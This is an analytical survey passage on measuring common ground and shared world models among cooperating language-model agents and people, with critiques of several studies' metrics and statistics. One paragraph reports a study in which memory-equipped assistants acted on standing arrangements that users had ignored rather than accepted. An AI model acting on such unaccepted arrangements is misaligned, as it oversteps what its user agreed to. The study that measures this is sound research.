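To find out whether A knows what B knows, a researcher can privately ask A a question such as "Where does B think the cup is?" and, at the same moment, ask B where the cup is. A is right if its answer matches B's, even if B is wrong about the cup. The researcher can use B's log instead of B's answer, but the log may not reflect what B's model has taken in.

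The score needs a baseline. Suppose that at the start of the tidy-house task, A tells B where the cup is. B now knows about two of A's four objects: the cup, from A's message, and the book, which B saw. The researcher asks A which of the four B knows about.

| Object | B's record | Answer if A assumes B knows whatever A knows | Answer if A goes only by its own messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | yes | yes | yes |
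| plate | no | yes | no |
| lamp | no | yes | no |
| book | yes | yes | no |
| Correct | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The assumption in the third column uses no information about B, and it is right more often when the robots' records overlap more. With the silent robots' overlap of 0.92, it would be right at least 92% of the time. A fair test therefore concentrates on things that only one of the two robots has recorded. Even then, the question itself may give A new information, since asking whether B knows about the kettle reveals that there is one.

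Belief-sensitive messaging tests for the same ability in behaviour by measuring whether robots favour news their partner hasn't seen. The probe is more direct, and it can test another level of belief by asking B whether A thinks B knows where the cup is.

### MindCraft

In 2021, Bara and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in a shared environment by putting paired questions to Minecraft players. Across 100 games, they asked whether a player had made a certain material, whether a player knew how to make it, and what a player was making at that moment. One question in each pair was about the partner, so matching answers usually mean that one player was right about the other.

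Answers about finished materials matched about 80% of the time throughout the game, while answers about what the partner was currently making matched about 12% of the time at the start and over 60% by the end. Players could see a finished block, but had to work out or be told what their partner was trying to do. When they disagreed about the current task, they had exchanged fewer messages beforehand, on average.

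In eight of the 32 games in a pilot, both players had the complete recipe and the same tools, but they didn't recognize that they knew the same things. Their answers about each other's knowledge matched only 52.9% of the time, whereas near-perfect agreement would be expected if they had realized this. The figure is rough, because the printed percentages suggest there were only 17 pairs of answers.

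Counting each match as common ground sets a lower standard than Stalnaker's, because the questions only cover what one player believes about the other. Bara and colleagues also trained models to predict a partner's state of mind and concluded that the shared surroundings and visible activity contributed more than language did. A later study, *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023), builds on the same platform to examine how partners work out the complete plan when each has only part of it.

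### Three directors and a builder

With more than two people, there are more beliefs about beliefs to keep track of. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, recorded ten groups of four people building a Lego structure three blocks wide, deep and high. Three "directors" each had a picture of a different side but didn't know which side it showed. The fourth person, the builder, had no picture but was the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The puzzle ended when all three directors agreed that the structure matched their pictures, and the group succeeded only if it did. Group 7 took 54 minutes and failed, while the other nine groups took about seven minutes on average.

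The researchers wanted to know whether a program could track the group's common ground from a record of speech, gestures and block movements. They built a rule-based tracker on dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how beliefs change when something happens. Its three rules are that people believe what they see, what they act on and what they say. When at least two people accept the same statement, such as that a red block is on a green one, the tracker adds it to their common ground. If someone expresses doubt, the tracker temporarily removes that person from those who accept the statement, and if someone denies the statement, the tracker deletes it. Human annotators had already labelled who accepted, doubted or denied what, so the tracker didn't have to interpret raw conversation.

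Zhu and colleagues compared the tracker with three language models, using the Dice coefficient to measure the overlap between two sets *X* and *Y*:

Dice = 2|*X* ∩ *Y*| / (|*X*| + |*Y*|)

This measure runs from 0 to 1, like the overlap in observation convergence, but gives somewhat higher values between those endpoints. The robots' starting records share only the book, so the measure is 2 × 1/(4 + 4) = 0.25, while the overlap is 0.14.

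These are the nine successful groups' average scores at the end of the dialogue, with the average per turn in brackets. GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini where GPT-5-mini left out answers.

| What the program had to produce | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 | Rule-based tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The structure, from block movements only | 0.049 (0.219) | 0.107 (0.276) | 0.159 (0.382) | – |
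| The structure, from speech, gestures and movements | 0.471 (0.118) | 0.668 (0.139) | 0.250 (0.029) | 0.369 (0.062) |
| The group's common ground, compared with the tracker's version | 0.221 (0.140) | 0.138 (0.115) | 0.363 (0.288) | – |

Qwen was clearly better than the tracker at predicting the final structure. The tracker did better than the GPT models, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. All the language models disagreed with the tracker about the group's common ground. But the tracker is itself unreliable, since its version of the common ground overlapped with the finished structure by only 0.369, so the disagreement doesn't mean the models were wrong.

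The finished structure is also an imperfect standard. Zhu and colleagues treat it as the observable result of what the group accepted, but a builder may place a block because one director asks for it, even though the other two directors can't tell whether it is right.

In Group 7, Qwen and GPT both scored a perfect 1 for matching the tracker's common ground. Zhu and colleagues explain that the group was so confused that it had little common ground, and that the models correctly returned small or empty sets. This explanation is incomplete, because the tracker's beliefs about Group 7 had an overlap of 0.226 with the actual structure, and an empty set would have had none. In any case, detecting that a group agrees on almost nothing is easier than listing what it agrees on.

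### Counting what a group agrees on

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) also extracts common ground from dialogue, but with a language model instead of hand-written rules. In one task, a group of simulated participants works out the weights of five coloured blocks. An additional "intervention agent" prompts the others to stop and reconsider, without supplying answers. After each turn, GPT-4o lists the statements the group has agreed on, such as "green = 20g" or "purple is heavier than green". Because the true weights are known, the researchers can check each statement.

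They adjust the size of the common ground for errors with the formula

*N*_adj = α *N* (1 − *p*/100)

where *N* is the number of agreed statements at the end, *p* is the percentage that are wrong and α is a scaling factor. The paper suggests 1.5 as an example, but the printed results fit a value near 1. The table compares three ways of training the intervention agent. PPO and DPO are widely used methods for training a model on preferences, and FAAF is the research group's own method, which trains the agent to respond to disagreements.

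| Training method | Agreed statements | Wrong statements | Adjusted size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.78 | 7.0% | 3.25 |
| FAAF | 5.14 | 7.1% | 4.58 |
| DPO | 5.71 | 16.6% | 4.91 |

Groups with the DPO agent agreed on the most statements and were wrong the most often, but they still rank first after the adjustment. Nath and colleagues describe the formula as penalizing errors, but with α at 1 it only counts the correct statements. A group with five correct statements scores 5, and if it adds a false one, it still scores 5 (6 × 5/6). Subtracting the wrong statements from the correct ones would penalize errors, and would give FAAF a score of about 4.4 and DPO about 3.8.

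A second condition gives reason to doubt the count itself. The researchers told participants to acknowledge the agent's interventions but not act on them, which would be expected to limit agreement. With FAAF, the number of agreed statements still rose from 5.14 to 8.30. Nath and colleagues suggest that participants kept returning to the same claims and rephrasing them, which stabilized their shared beliefs and which the evaluation counted as accumulated common ground. GPT-4o may also have counted several versions of one claim separately. Nobody asked the participants privately what they believed, so the transcripts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

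### CRAFT

Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *CRAFT*, gave the puzzle with three directors and a builder to language models. They tested 15 models as directors, on 20 structures with 20 turns each. The builder was always GPT-4o-mini, and a program supplied it with up to five moves that would make progress, so that failures would mostly reflect the directors' messages. Each director first wrote private reasoning and then a public message. This allowed the researchers to look for three kinds of failure, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

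| Score | Material judged | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial grounding | one director's private reasoning | the right missing block, layer and size, and a move the builder can carry out |
| Mind modelling | one director's public message | new information, use of what only this director can see, and acknowledgement of conflicts with other directors |
| Pragmatic sufficiency | all the messages in a turn | enough information for a rational builder to find at least one correct move |

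A director who has the wrong layer in mind fails on the first score, and one who repeats what a colleague has just pointed out fails on the second. The third score can be low even when every director does well individually, for example if the directors ask for different things and the builder can't tell which request to follow.

The seven proprietary models scored higher than the eight open ones on spatial grounding (0.829 against 0.658) and mind modelling (0.642 against 0.502), but they made less progress on the structures (0.387 against 0.525, on a scale from 0 to 1). Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress, at 0.675, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285, less than half the score of the small open model Mistral 7B.

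The researchers attribute much of this to "correction spirals". Directors who made good use of their own view tended to ask the builder to remove blocks, often before there was anything to correct, and the team ran out of turns. Differences in unnecessary removals account for 61% of the variation in progress between models. That fits the explanation, but 15 models are too few to establish cause and effect.

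Spatial grounding and mind modelling were almost the same whether or not the builder then made one of the recommended moves. Pragmatic sufficiency was much lower when the builder didn't, but this is partly true by definition, because the judge was asked whether the messages pointed to such a move.

The mind-modelling score measures a director's understanding of the other agents only indirectly, because the judge grades the director's message and nobody asks the director what the others know. A director could understand the other agents perfectly and still write a redundant message, or write a useful one by luck. Nath and colleagues say that the label isn't a claim about the models' ability to understand other minds. They also did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

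### Agreement in words

Most of these methods rely on what agents say they accept, which is weak evidence of common ground. The two robots in Episode 315 explicitly agreed that the kettle was in the entryway, and by Stalnaker's definition this may well have been common ground, even though it was false. In other cases, people or agents seem to agree but have different things in mind, as in the dialogue about Torch and PyTorch.

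Language models may also show signs of grounding without having a shared plan. Poelitz and colleagues warn that a model can repeat a partner's words or settle on the same expressions simply because of how it generates text. They prefer to check whether the partners coordinate their actions, though a team can also coordinate by dividing the work.

Agents are poor at recognizing whether anyone has agreed to something. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that remember earlier conversations. In each pair of histories, the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. The user accepts in one history and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. Across four models and six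 memory conditions, the best combinations got both cases right in only 23% of pairs.

Giving the assistants more information about their own proposals often made them more likely to act on ones the user had ignored. A Qwen model with the Mem0 memory system acted on 26% of ignored proposals, and on 53% when the content of the proposals was added to its memory. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped some models, but not all. An assistant that treats an ignored proposal as settled believes it is common ground, while the user does not.

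How much a reply proves depends on its content. If B reports that the cup is on the kitchen floor and A answers "OK", A's model may not have used the report. If A answers that it will bring the plate from the same room on its way, the model has probably combined the report with its own record. A researcher can check by pausing the run at that point and asking each robot privately where the cup is, who is going to fetch it, and how its partner would answer both questions. If both robots answer "I am" to the second question, they are about to duplicate each other's trip to the kitchen again.

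## Telling a shared model from a division of labour

The robots can avoid another wasted trip to the kitchen in two ways. They can tell each other everything they have found and plan from the same information, or they can agree that the kitchen is B's job. Someone watching the rest of the run might see no difference, because in both cases B goes into the kitchen and A stays out.

The job depends on a set of facts, such as where each of the seven objects is. A's actions depend on some of these facts and B's on others. The robots have divided the task to the extent that these two groups of facts don't overlap. They share a world model to the extent that both have true beliefs about all the facts, including those that only the partner acts on. A team can do both, since robots that have shared all their information may still take half the house each. A test for a shared model therefore has to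 find out whether A knows the facts that only B acts on. A's behaviour can't reveal this while everything goes to plan, because it doesn't depend on those facts.

The share of work each agent does also doesn't distinguish a shared model from a division of labour. In the household runs by Szlatincsán and colleagues, one agent controlled a robot and the other a simulated person. The robot completed between 52.4% and 60.7% of the subtasks in all 32 combinations of model and condition, whether or not the software merged the two agents' records.

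### Disturbing the plan

An experimenter can tell a shared model from a division of labour by making something go wrong. Suppose agent A has been clearing the west half of the house and agent B the east half, and the kettle is still on the floor of the east bedroom.

| Disturbance | If the robots share a world model | If they have only divided the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| The robots swap halves. | A drives straight to the kettle. | A searches the east half. |
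| B stops working. | A finishes B's half without searching. | A searches, or stops once its own half is clear. |
| The kettle moves to the west half while only A is watching. | A can warn B that the kettle has moved. | A shelves what looks like a new object, and B goes back to the bedroom for it. |
| The experimenter privately asks A what is in the east half. | A names the kettle and the bedroom. | A guesses or doesn't know. |

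The effects may be small. If the east half has four rooms and the kettle is equally likely to be in any of them, an uninformed robot enters 2.5 rooms on average to find the kettle, while an informed robot enters one. A language model that guesses well will average fewer than 2.5 rooms, so the objects should be in unlikely places. The experimenter should also switch off the message channel when the disturbance happens, because otherwise A can ask B.

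For talking household robots, these four tests are proposals. Researchers have run related tests in other settings, but most of those tests examined something other than knowledge of the surroundings.

The role swap comes from research on children and apes. Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, gave pairs two tasks in which the partners had different roles. Both species cooperated successfully. When the partners reversed roles, the children benefited from their experience in the other role and the chimpanzees did not. Observing only the successful cooperation would have missed this difference. The researchers conclude that children combine both roles in a single "birds-eye-view" format. However, the children carried over knowledge of a role, which is different from knowing where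 things are.

*Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) used role swaps to build a shared model instead of testing for one. Its 36 participants worked on a task in which a person places screws and a robot drills them. Some trained the robot by swapping roles with it in a virtual environment, and others by rating its actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot's plan matched what the person wanted it to do more closely after swapping than after rating. In the real task, pairs that had swapped roles also spent 71% more time moving simultaneously, and the person spent 41% less time idle. The robot's model of its partner consisted of probabilities for what the person would do next, so the model too concerned who does what.

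*Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) reports an experiment in which an adult partner stopped taking part midway through a shared activity. Every child, aged 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to bring the adult back, but none of the three chimpanzees did. This may be evidence of a shared goal, but a child can want a partner back without knowing anything about the partner's half of the job.

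*TeamTR* (2026) reports that replacing the smallest of a team's three language models with a much larger one during training immediately lowered the team's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 18%. The score recovered gradually, and adjusting the new model on 500 sample contexts beforehand largely prevented the drop. So a team can depend on one model's particular behaviour even when the replacement is much larger, but a lower score doesn't show what information the other models had about the replaced model's part of the task.

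A slow reaction to a disturbance is also ambiguous. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* that language-model agents often continue an outdated plan long after a partner has visibly switched to something else. The researchers count the decisions in which an agent correctly estimates what its partner is doing but still picks an action that doesn't fit. If A keeps tidying the west half after B stops, A may have noticed the change and failed to act on it, so the experimenter should also ask A a private question when introducing the disturbance.

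For moved objects, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a text game in which objects change containers while characters leave and re-enter a room. It scores the action the tested model chooses, so it doesn't rely on what the model reports about anyone's beliefs. The game tests whether a single model tracks who has seen what, so a version for teams would need a partner and a message channel. MindCraft comes closest to the private question about B's rooms. In that study, Bara and colleagues asked Minecraft players about their partner's materials and current activity.

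### Roles without messages

One can also look for division directly in what agents do. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50 and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents exchange no messages, don't see each other's guesses and don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

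Suppose the target is 47. If all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, and if all ten then guess 4, it is 40. They will never reach 47 if they always guess the same number as each other. They succeed if seven of them settle on 5 and three on 4.

Riedl looked for such complementary behaviour by splitting up the information that the agents' guesses carry about what happens next. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the general method. For two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ and a target *Y*,

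*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic

The left-hand side is the total information the two sources give about the target. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. The standard example of synergy is "exclusive or", as with a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, you can work out whether the lamp is on by looking at both switches, but you learn nothing about it from one alone.

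| How the lamp works | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches always have the same position, and the lamp follows them. | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp follows one switch, and the other does nothing. | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

For every pair of agents, Riedl calculated how much synergistic information their current guesses gave about their next ones. Short runs produce some apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. The shuffles work on a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. A row shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents, which keeps their sum but destroys any lasting roles. A column shuffle rearranges the guesses in time, which keeps the roles but disrupts the way agents adjust to each other. The paper describes the column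 shuffle in two ways, as shifting agents' sequences and as moving blocks of rounds for all agents together. Moving whole blocks disrupts the adjustment less, because guesses from the same round stay matched.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Content | Groups with significant synergy between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | the rules, and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range | 37% |
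| Persona | the same, plus a character, such as an engineer who likes classical music | 44% |
| Think of others | a persona, plus advice to consider what others might guess and to complement them | 18% |

By this count, the think-of-others prompt produced the least synergy. But it was the only prompt with significant synergy in a stricter comparison with simulated agents that only follow the midpoint rule, so the conclusion depends a good deal on which comparison is used. Other results favour the think-of-others prompt more clearly. More groups developed lasting differences between agents under this prompt, and it was the only one under which three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error better than shuffled data did.

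None of this made the groups significantly more successful. GPT-4.1's success rates were similar with all three prompts, and three of the four other models did better with the persona prompt than with the think-of-others prompt. Qwen3 groups, for example, succeeded 71% of the time with personas and 58% when they also had to think of others. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about what the other agents might be doing.

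In the GPT-4.1 data, Riedl did find that redundancy and synergy in the first ten rounds together predicted success (an interaction of 0.24, *p* = 0.014), though neither did by itself. Riedl interprets redundancy as a shared direction and synergy as complementary roles, so on this reading performance rose only when a group had both. This fits the game, because ten identical agents share a direction but can't reach 47, and ten agents with different habits will also miss it if they have no common response to "too high". Still, this is a correlation in one game, and the evidence that the think-of-others prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

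The method measures how the agents coordinate their behaviour, not what they believe. They had no surroundings to explore, and the analysis used only their guesses. An agent that always guesses a little low can fill a useful role without knowing what the others are doing.

The same decomposition could be applied to beliefs by using the robots' private answers as the sources. Suppose an experimenter runs the tidy-house task many times, puts the kettle in each of four rooms equally often, and asks both robots where it is. The kettle's location carries 2 bits of information. If the robots have pooled their knowledge, either answer gives the full 2 bits, so the information is redundant. If they have only split the rooms, the 2 bits are unique to B. The experiment would still need a baseline without communication and a check on accuracy. A robot that always named the room next door would be wrong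 every time, but its answers would still carry the full 2 bits.

### Actions that contributed to success

Shu and colleagues measure teamwork in AgentWorld with Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), the share of a team's actions that a language model judges to have contributed to success. CCE is 0 if the team failed.

In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard must make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. The lumberjack passes on logs, which become sticks and then the staff. In the example run, 12 of the team's 27 actions contributed, so CCE is 0.44.

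A human annotator agreed with the language model on 69 of 84 such judgments. But Gemini 3 Flash's average CCE of 0.320 includes a zero for every failed task, and it averaged 0.609 on the tasks it completed. Shu and colleagues' statement that less than a third of its actions contributed to success therefore reflects its failure rate as much as wasted effort.

CCE does not measure what the agents know. It treats useful reports and useful room assignments alike, and sharing backup information that nobody ends up needing can only lower it. If B tells A about the kettle but then fetches it itself, the report counts as wasted, even though it would have saved A a search if B had broken down.

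### Knowing who knows

Team members may reasonably not learn what their teammates already know if the team has a good transactive memory, an idea the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced in the mid-1980s. If one partner keeps track of the bills and the other of birthdays, neither has to learn both, as long as each remembers what the other keeps track of.

In a 1991 experiment, Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond gave a memory task to dating couples and to pairs of strangers, and told some pairs which partner should remember which topics. The instructions improved the strangers' recall but worsened the couples'. A likely reason is that the couples already had their own way of dividing up what to remember, and the imposed one interfered with it.

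Larger teams save more deliveries by keeping track of who knows what instead of pooling everything. Suppose ten robots each find ten objects. Sending each of the 100 findings to the nine other robots takes 900 deliveries. If each robot instead tells the other nine which rooms it covers, that takes 90 deliveries, plus a question and an answer whenever a robot needs information about another's rooms. Pooling takes fewer deliveries only if the robots ask more than 405 such questions. With two robots, there is little to keep track of, because A can only ask B.

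Agents that rely on asking each other need to know who has what and what has already happened, and they can get both wrong. Shu and colleagues classified 61 faulty messages from Gemini 3 Flash's runs. In ten of them, an agent mistook its own role or asked the wrong teammate for something. Another 23 were out of date or redundant, such as a question about sticks after the wizard had finished the staff.

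Some evidence from household tasks also favours knowing what a partner is doing over knowing everything the partner has found. Besides merging the agents' records, Szlatincsán and colleagues tested a condition in which agents in the same room could see each other's current activity, such as "Picking apple_0". The table gives the share of actions that were unnecessary rearrangements:

| Model | Neither | Merged records | Visible activity |
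|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% | 69.6% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 43.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 38.2% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.1% |

With all four models, seeing the partner's activity reduced unnecessary moves more than merged records did. But the three stronger models had somewhat shorter runs with merged records than with visible activity. The comparison is imperfect because agents that could see their partner's activity also received what the partner could see at that moment. Asking agents to predict their partner's next action was less useful and lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

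### Differences that don't matter

If agents don't need to agree about everything, they need some way of telling when they agree enough. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, proposes a condition. Let *q* be the two agents' estimates of something. When they compare notes they learn only part of *q*, and Ω(*q*) is the set of all pairs of estimates that would have produced the same comparison. Let [*q*] be the set of pairs that lead to the same result in the task. The comparison is sufficient if, for every *q*,

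Ω(*q*) ⊆ [*q*]

Every possibility the comparison leaves open must lead to the same result. Mastrogiovanni calls this *relational sufficiency* and illustrates it with two versions of a hand-off.

An object is moving towards a hand-off point. Agent A observes it at 1 second and estimates that it has 12 metres to go at 2 metres per second, so it should arrive at 1 + 12/2 = 7 seconds. Agent B observes it at 3 seconds and estimates that 4 seconds remain, which also gives 7. The agents check only the difference between their estimated arrival times, which is 0. It would also be 0 if both had estimated an arrival time of 5 seconds, or 9.

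**Relative timing.** If the agents only have to act at the same moment, it doesn't matter whether they both act at 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Every possibility the comparison leaves open gives the same result, so the condition holds and the agents need no more information.

Suppose the object arrives at 5 seconds and each agent must act within half a second of that. The agents succeed if they both estimate 5 seconds and fail if they both estimate 7, but the difference between their estimates is 0 in both cases. The condition therefore does not hold, even though the agents agree perfectly.

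To fix this, the agents need a fact from their surroundings, which Mastrogiovanni calls an *anchor*. Suppose the object always passes a mark 1.5 seconds before it arrives, and A sees it pass at 3.5 seconds. A can work out that the object will arrive at 5 seconds, so its own estimate was 2 seconds late. B's estimate was equal to A's, so it was also 2 seconds late, and A's single observation corrects both.

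Mastrogiovanni also derives a minimum number of anchors, which is the number of independent ways the estimates could shift slightly that would change the result but not the comparison. In the example, the comparison misses only one kind of shift, in which both estimates move by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect relative timing, which therefore needs no anchors, but it does affect the true time, which needs at least one. Agents that only need to succeed can manage with less than a full measurement. If a signal confirms that A's estimate is within 0.2 seconds of the truth, and the two estimates differ by at most 0.3 seconds, then B's is within 0.5 seconds and both agents are in time.

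These are calculations about an idealized case, and the paper includes no experiments. But they give a precise sense in which a shared world model can be more than a team needs. After A and B split the rooms, A can't tell which eastern room contains the kettle. B will shelve it wherever it is, so the house will be tidy in every case and the condition holds.

### Is a shared model unnecessary?

It is tempting to conclude that A never needs to know what is in B's half. The argument has three premises:

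1. Agents need to settle only those differences that could change the result of their task.
2. Once they have divided the task, nothing in B's half affects what A should do.
3. The task and the division stay the same until the job is done.

The first premise is nearly true by definition if "need" means what success requires. Knowledge beyond that could still make the team faster.

The second is true only of some jobs. In the tidy house, it fails if the robots are competing for the last free shelf, or if each thinks the hall is in the other's half. It fails more often when one agent's work depends on another's. Shu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash agents that couldn't communicate but had a human-written plan that gave each agent a part. These agents succeeded in 17.6% of tasks, compared with 22.9% for silent agents without a plan and 52.0% for agents that could chat. The first two percentages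 fit 6 out of 34 tasks and 8 out of 35, so the plan may have made no real difference, but a fixed division clearly didn't make up for the loss of communication. Shu and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't check their teammates' progress or repair the plan. The missing information may have been fairly modest, though, since a woodworker has to know when the logs are ready but doesn't need a map of the forest.

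The third premise is the weakest, because tasks change and partners fail. Mastrogiovanni's condition applies to one fixed task at a time. An agent that may face several tasks has to preserve every distinction that matters to any of them, and the paper leaves open how to choose what to keep. If the owner asks A for the kettle, or B's battery dies, A needs to know where the kettle is, but anything only B knew is lost when B fails. Riedl and Rosas make the general point that redundant information is robust because it exists in more than one place.

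A doesn't need to know everything in advance, since it can ask B if the task changes and search if B fails. The value of telling A beforehand depends on how likely B is to fail and how long A's search would take. If B needs three steps to report the kettle, toy and vase, and A would need 60 to find them, reporting saves steps on average when B fails in more than one job in twenty. Even when messages take no steps, reporting can do harm, because a longer record can confuse a weak model. This seems to have happened when Szlatincsán and colleagues merged records for the smaller Llama.

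B has more reason to share information that A can't find by searching. If the owner has told only B that the vase must not go on the top shelf, A could search every room and never learn this. B should tell A at the start, even if B almost never breaks down.

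## Separating belief alignment from task success

Researchers can't tell whether it helps A to know what B knows just by checking, over many runs, whether teams with more closely matching beliefs finish more tasks. That correlation could appear even if A's knowledge of B's half never made any difference, and it could be absent even if that knowledge always helped.

### Paths between alignment and success

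Alignment can cause success, as when A drives straight to the kettle because B has reported it. It can also be a by-product of the work. After the silent search, both robots know about all seven objects, but their matching records did not help them tidy the house. Alignment and success can also vary independently. In the hidden profile task run by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.6 agents with one design voted correctly 66.7% of the time, and those with another design never did. Both groups rated their shared understanding at 0.95, though each may have had only three agents.

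A model's general capability may also drive both belief alignment and task success. A capable model tells its partner what matters and also tidies well, so its teams would score high on both even if the shared information were useless. In MECoBench, Liu and colleagues found that models that did well alone also tended to do well in pairs that had to hand objects over, but the InternVL3.5 models did well alone and poorly in pairs.

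Task difficulty can make alignment look harmful. In the same benchmark, teams whose agents asked each other about their states or locations succeeded less often than teams whose agents didn't. The gap was 10.1 percentage points when agents could go anywhere and 15.5 when each had its own zone. Liu and colleagues interpret these questions as a sign that the task was hard. That seems right, since agents have more reason to ask when things are going badly.

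The outcome can also affect the overlap. A team that finishes early stops exploring, while a failing team may search until its steps run out. The failing robots see more of the house as a result and can end with more closely matching records. A receiver may also lack the skill to use what it learns. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) notes that even an agent that receives its partner's full observation may not turn it into a correct answer.

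Each of these paths calls for a different comparison:

| What could link overlap and success | Comparison that blocks it |
|---|---|
| A strong model informs its partner well and tidies well. | Use the same model in every condition and report how it does alone. |
| A small house makes it easy to agree and easy to finish. | Compare conditions on the same tasks. |
| The robots agree because both searched every room. | Give each robot the other's findings, so that neither has to repeat the search. |
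| Messages use up steps or distract the model. | Send irrelevant messages of the same length in the control condition. |
| Messages assign rooms, and the assignment does the work. | Send assignments without reports, and reports without assignments. |
| Failing teams search longer and so overlap more. | Measure overlap at a fixed step, before any team finishes. |
| The kettle happened to be by the door. | Repeat each task many times. |

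However, researchers shouldn't compare only runs with the same number of steps, because that would hide the benefit when B's report saves A a search.

### Five averages from the household dialogue study

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared one silent condition with four in which the robots could talk. In SC, a message takes the place of an action, while in ACF the robots can send messages without giving up an action. An asterisk marks conditions whose prompt encourages more messages. Grounded overlap, used below, is BC excluding mentions of things neither robot had seen.

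| Condition | Success | BC | Grounded overlap | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| SC | 52.9% | 0.51 | 0.86 | 3.76 |
| SC* | 47.1% | 0.57 | 0.89 | 4.18 |
| ACF | 41.2% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 13.35 |
| ACF* | 39.2% | 0.63 | 0.87 | 19.15 |

Among the four talking conditions, success falls each time BC rises, and the correlation is almost exactly −1. The silent condition is highest on both measures, and including it changes the correlation to +0.74. Because adding one point reverses the correlation, we can't infer much from it about whether alignment helps or harms teams in general.

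Even the pattern across the four conditions is weaker evidence than it looks. If BC and success were unrelated, the four conditions would still rank in the same or exactly opposite order on both one time in twelve. The number of messages rises with BC across the conditions, so perhaps talking lowers success and BC rises alongside it. BC is also probably too high in ACF compared with SC, because the researchers' program missed most of the ungrounded mentions in free messages. If we use grounded overlap instead of BC, its correlation with success across the four conditions is +0.38.

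The cleanest comparisons are between SC and SC* and between ACF and ACF*, since only the prompt differs. Encouraging agents to send messages raised BC by 0.06 in SC and 0.02 in ACF, but success fell by 5.8 and 2.0 percentage points. If these rates come from 51 tasks, as they seem to, the drops are three tasks and one task. The paper reports *p* = 0.006 for the drop in SC, which is hard to believe. Even if six tasks had changed from success to failure and none from failure to success, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time.

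The averages show that a condition with higher measured overlap doesn't necessarily have more successes. But the better-aligned pairs may still have succeeded more often within every condition. Testing this would require measuring each pair's overlap partway through a run, then checking across runs of the same task whether pairs with higher overlap were more likely to go on to succeed.

### Changing the records directly

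Szlatincsán and colleagues come closest to an experiment on alignment itself, because their software edits the agents' records instead of relying on the agents to inform each other. The experimenters can switch three things on or off:

- **Merged records.** Agents in the same room automatically get each other's object records, with no sign of who found what.
- **Visible activity.** An agent in the same room as its partner sees what the partner is doing and receives whatever the partner can see at that moment.
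- **Prediction.** Before choosing an action, the agent has to predict its partner's next one.

This 2×2×2 design gives eight combinations, which the researchers ran with four models on 1,000 tasks each. The table gives the success rate and average number of simulator steps without prediction.

| Model | Neither | Merged records | Visible activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9%, 4,214 | 54.3%, 4,914 | 58.8%, 4,022 | 62.3%, 3,781 |
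| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0%, 3,056 | 76.9%, 3,041 | 76.2%, 3,425 | 77.5%, 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4%, 4,118 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 81.1%, 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3%, 3,857 | 82.2%, 2,951 | 83.6%, 3,112 | 82.4%, 2,794 |

Merging the records blocks several of the alternative paths because the merge uses no steps, contains no errors, assigns no work, and leaves the models and tasks unchanged. For the three stronger models, it saved up to a quarter of the steps but hardly changed task success. This may be partly because the limit of 20,000 simulator steps was several times the length of the average run, so saving steps seldom determined whether the agents finished a task. With a tighter limit, merging might have raised task success.

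Gemini and DeepSeek had their highest success rates with visible activity, but the margins were too small to distinguish from noise in a single run. Visible activity more clearly reduced unnecessary rearrangements. For these two models, either kind of information alone saved almost as many steps as both together.

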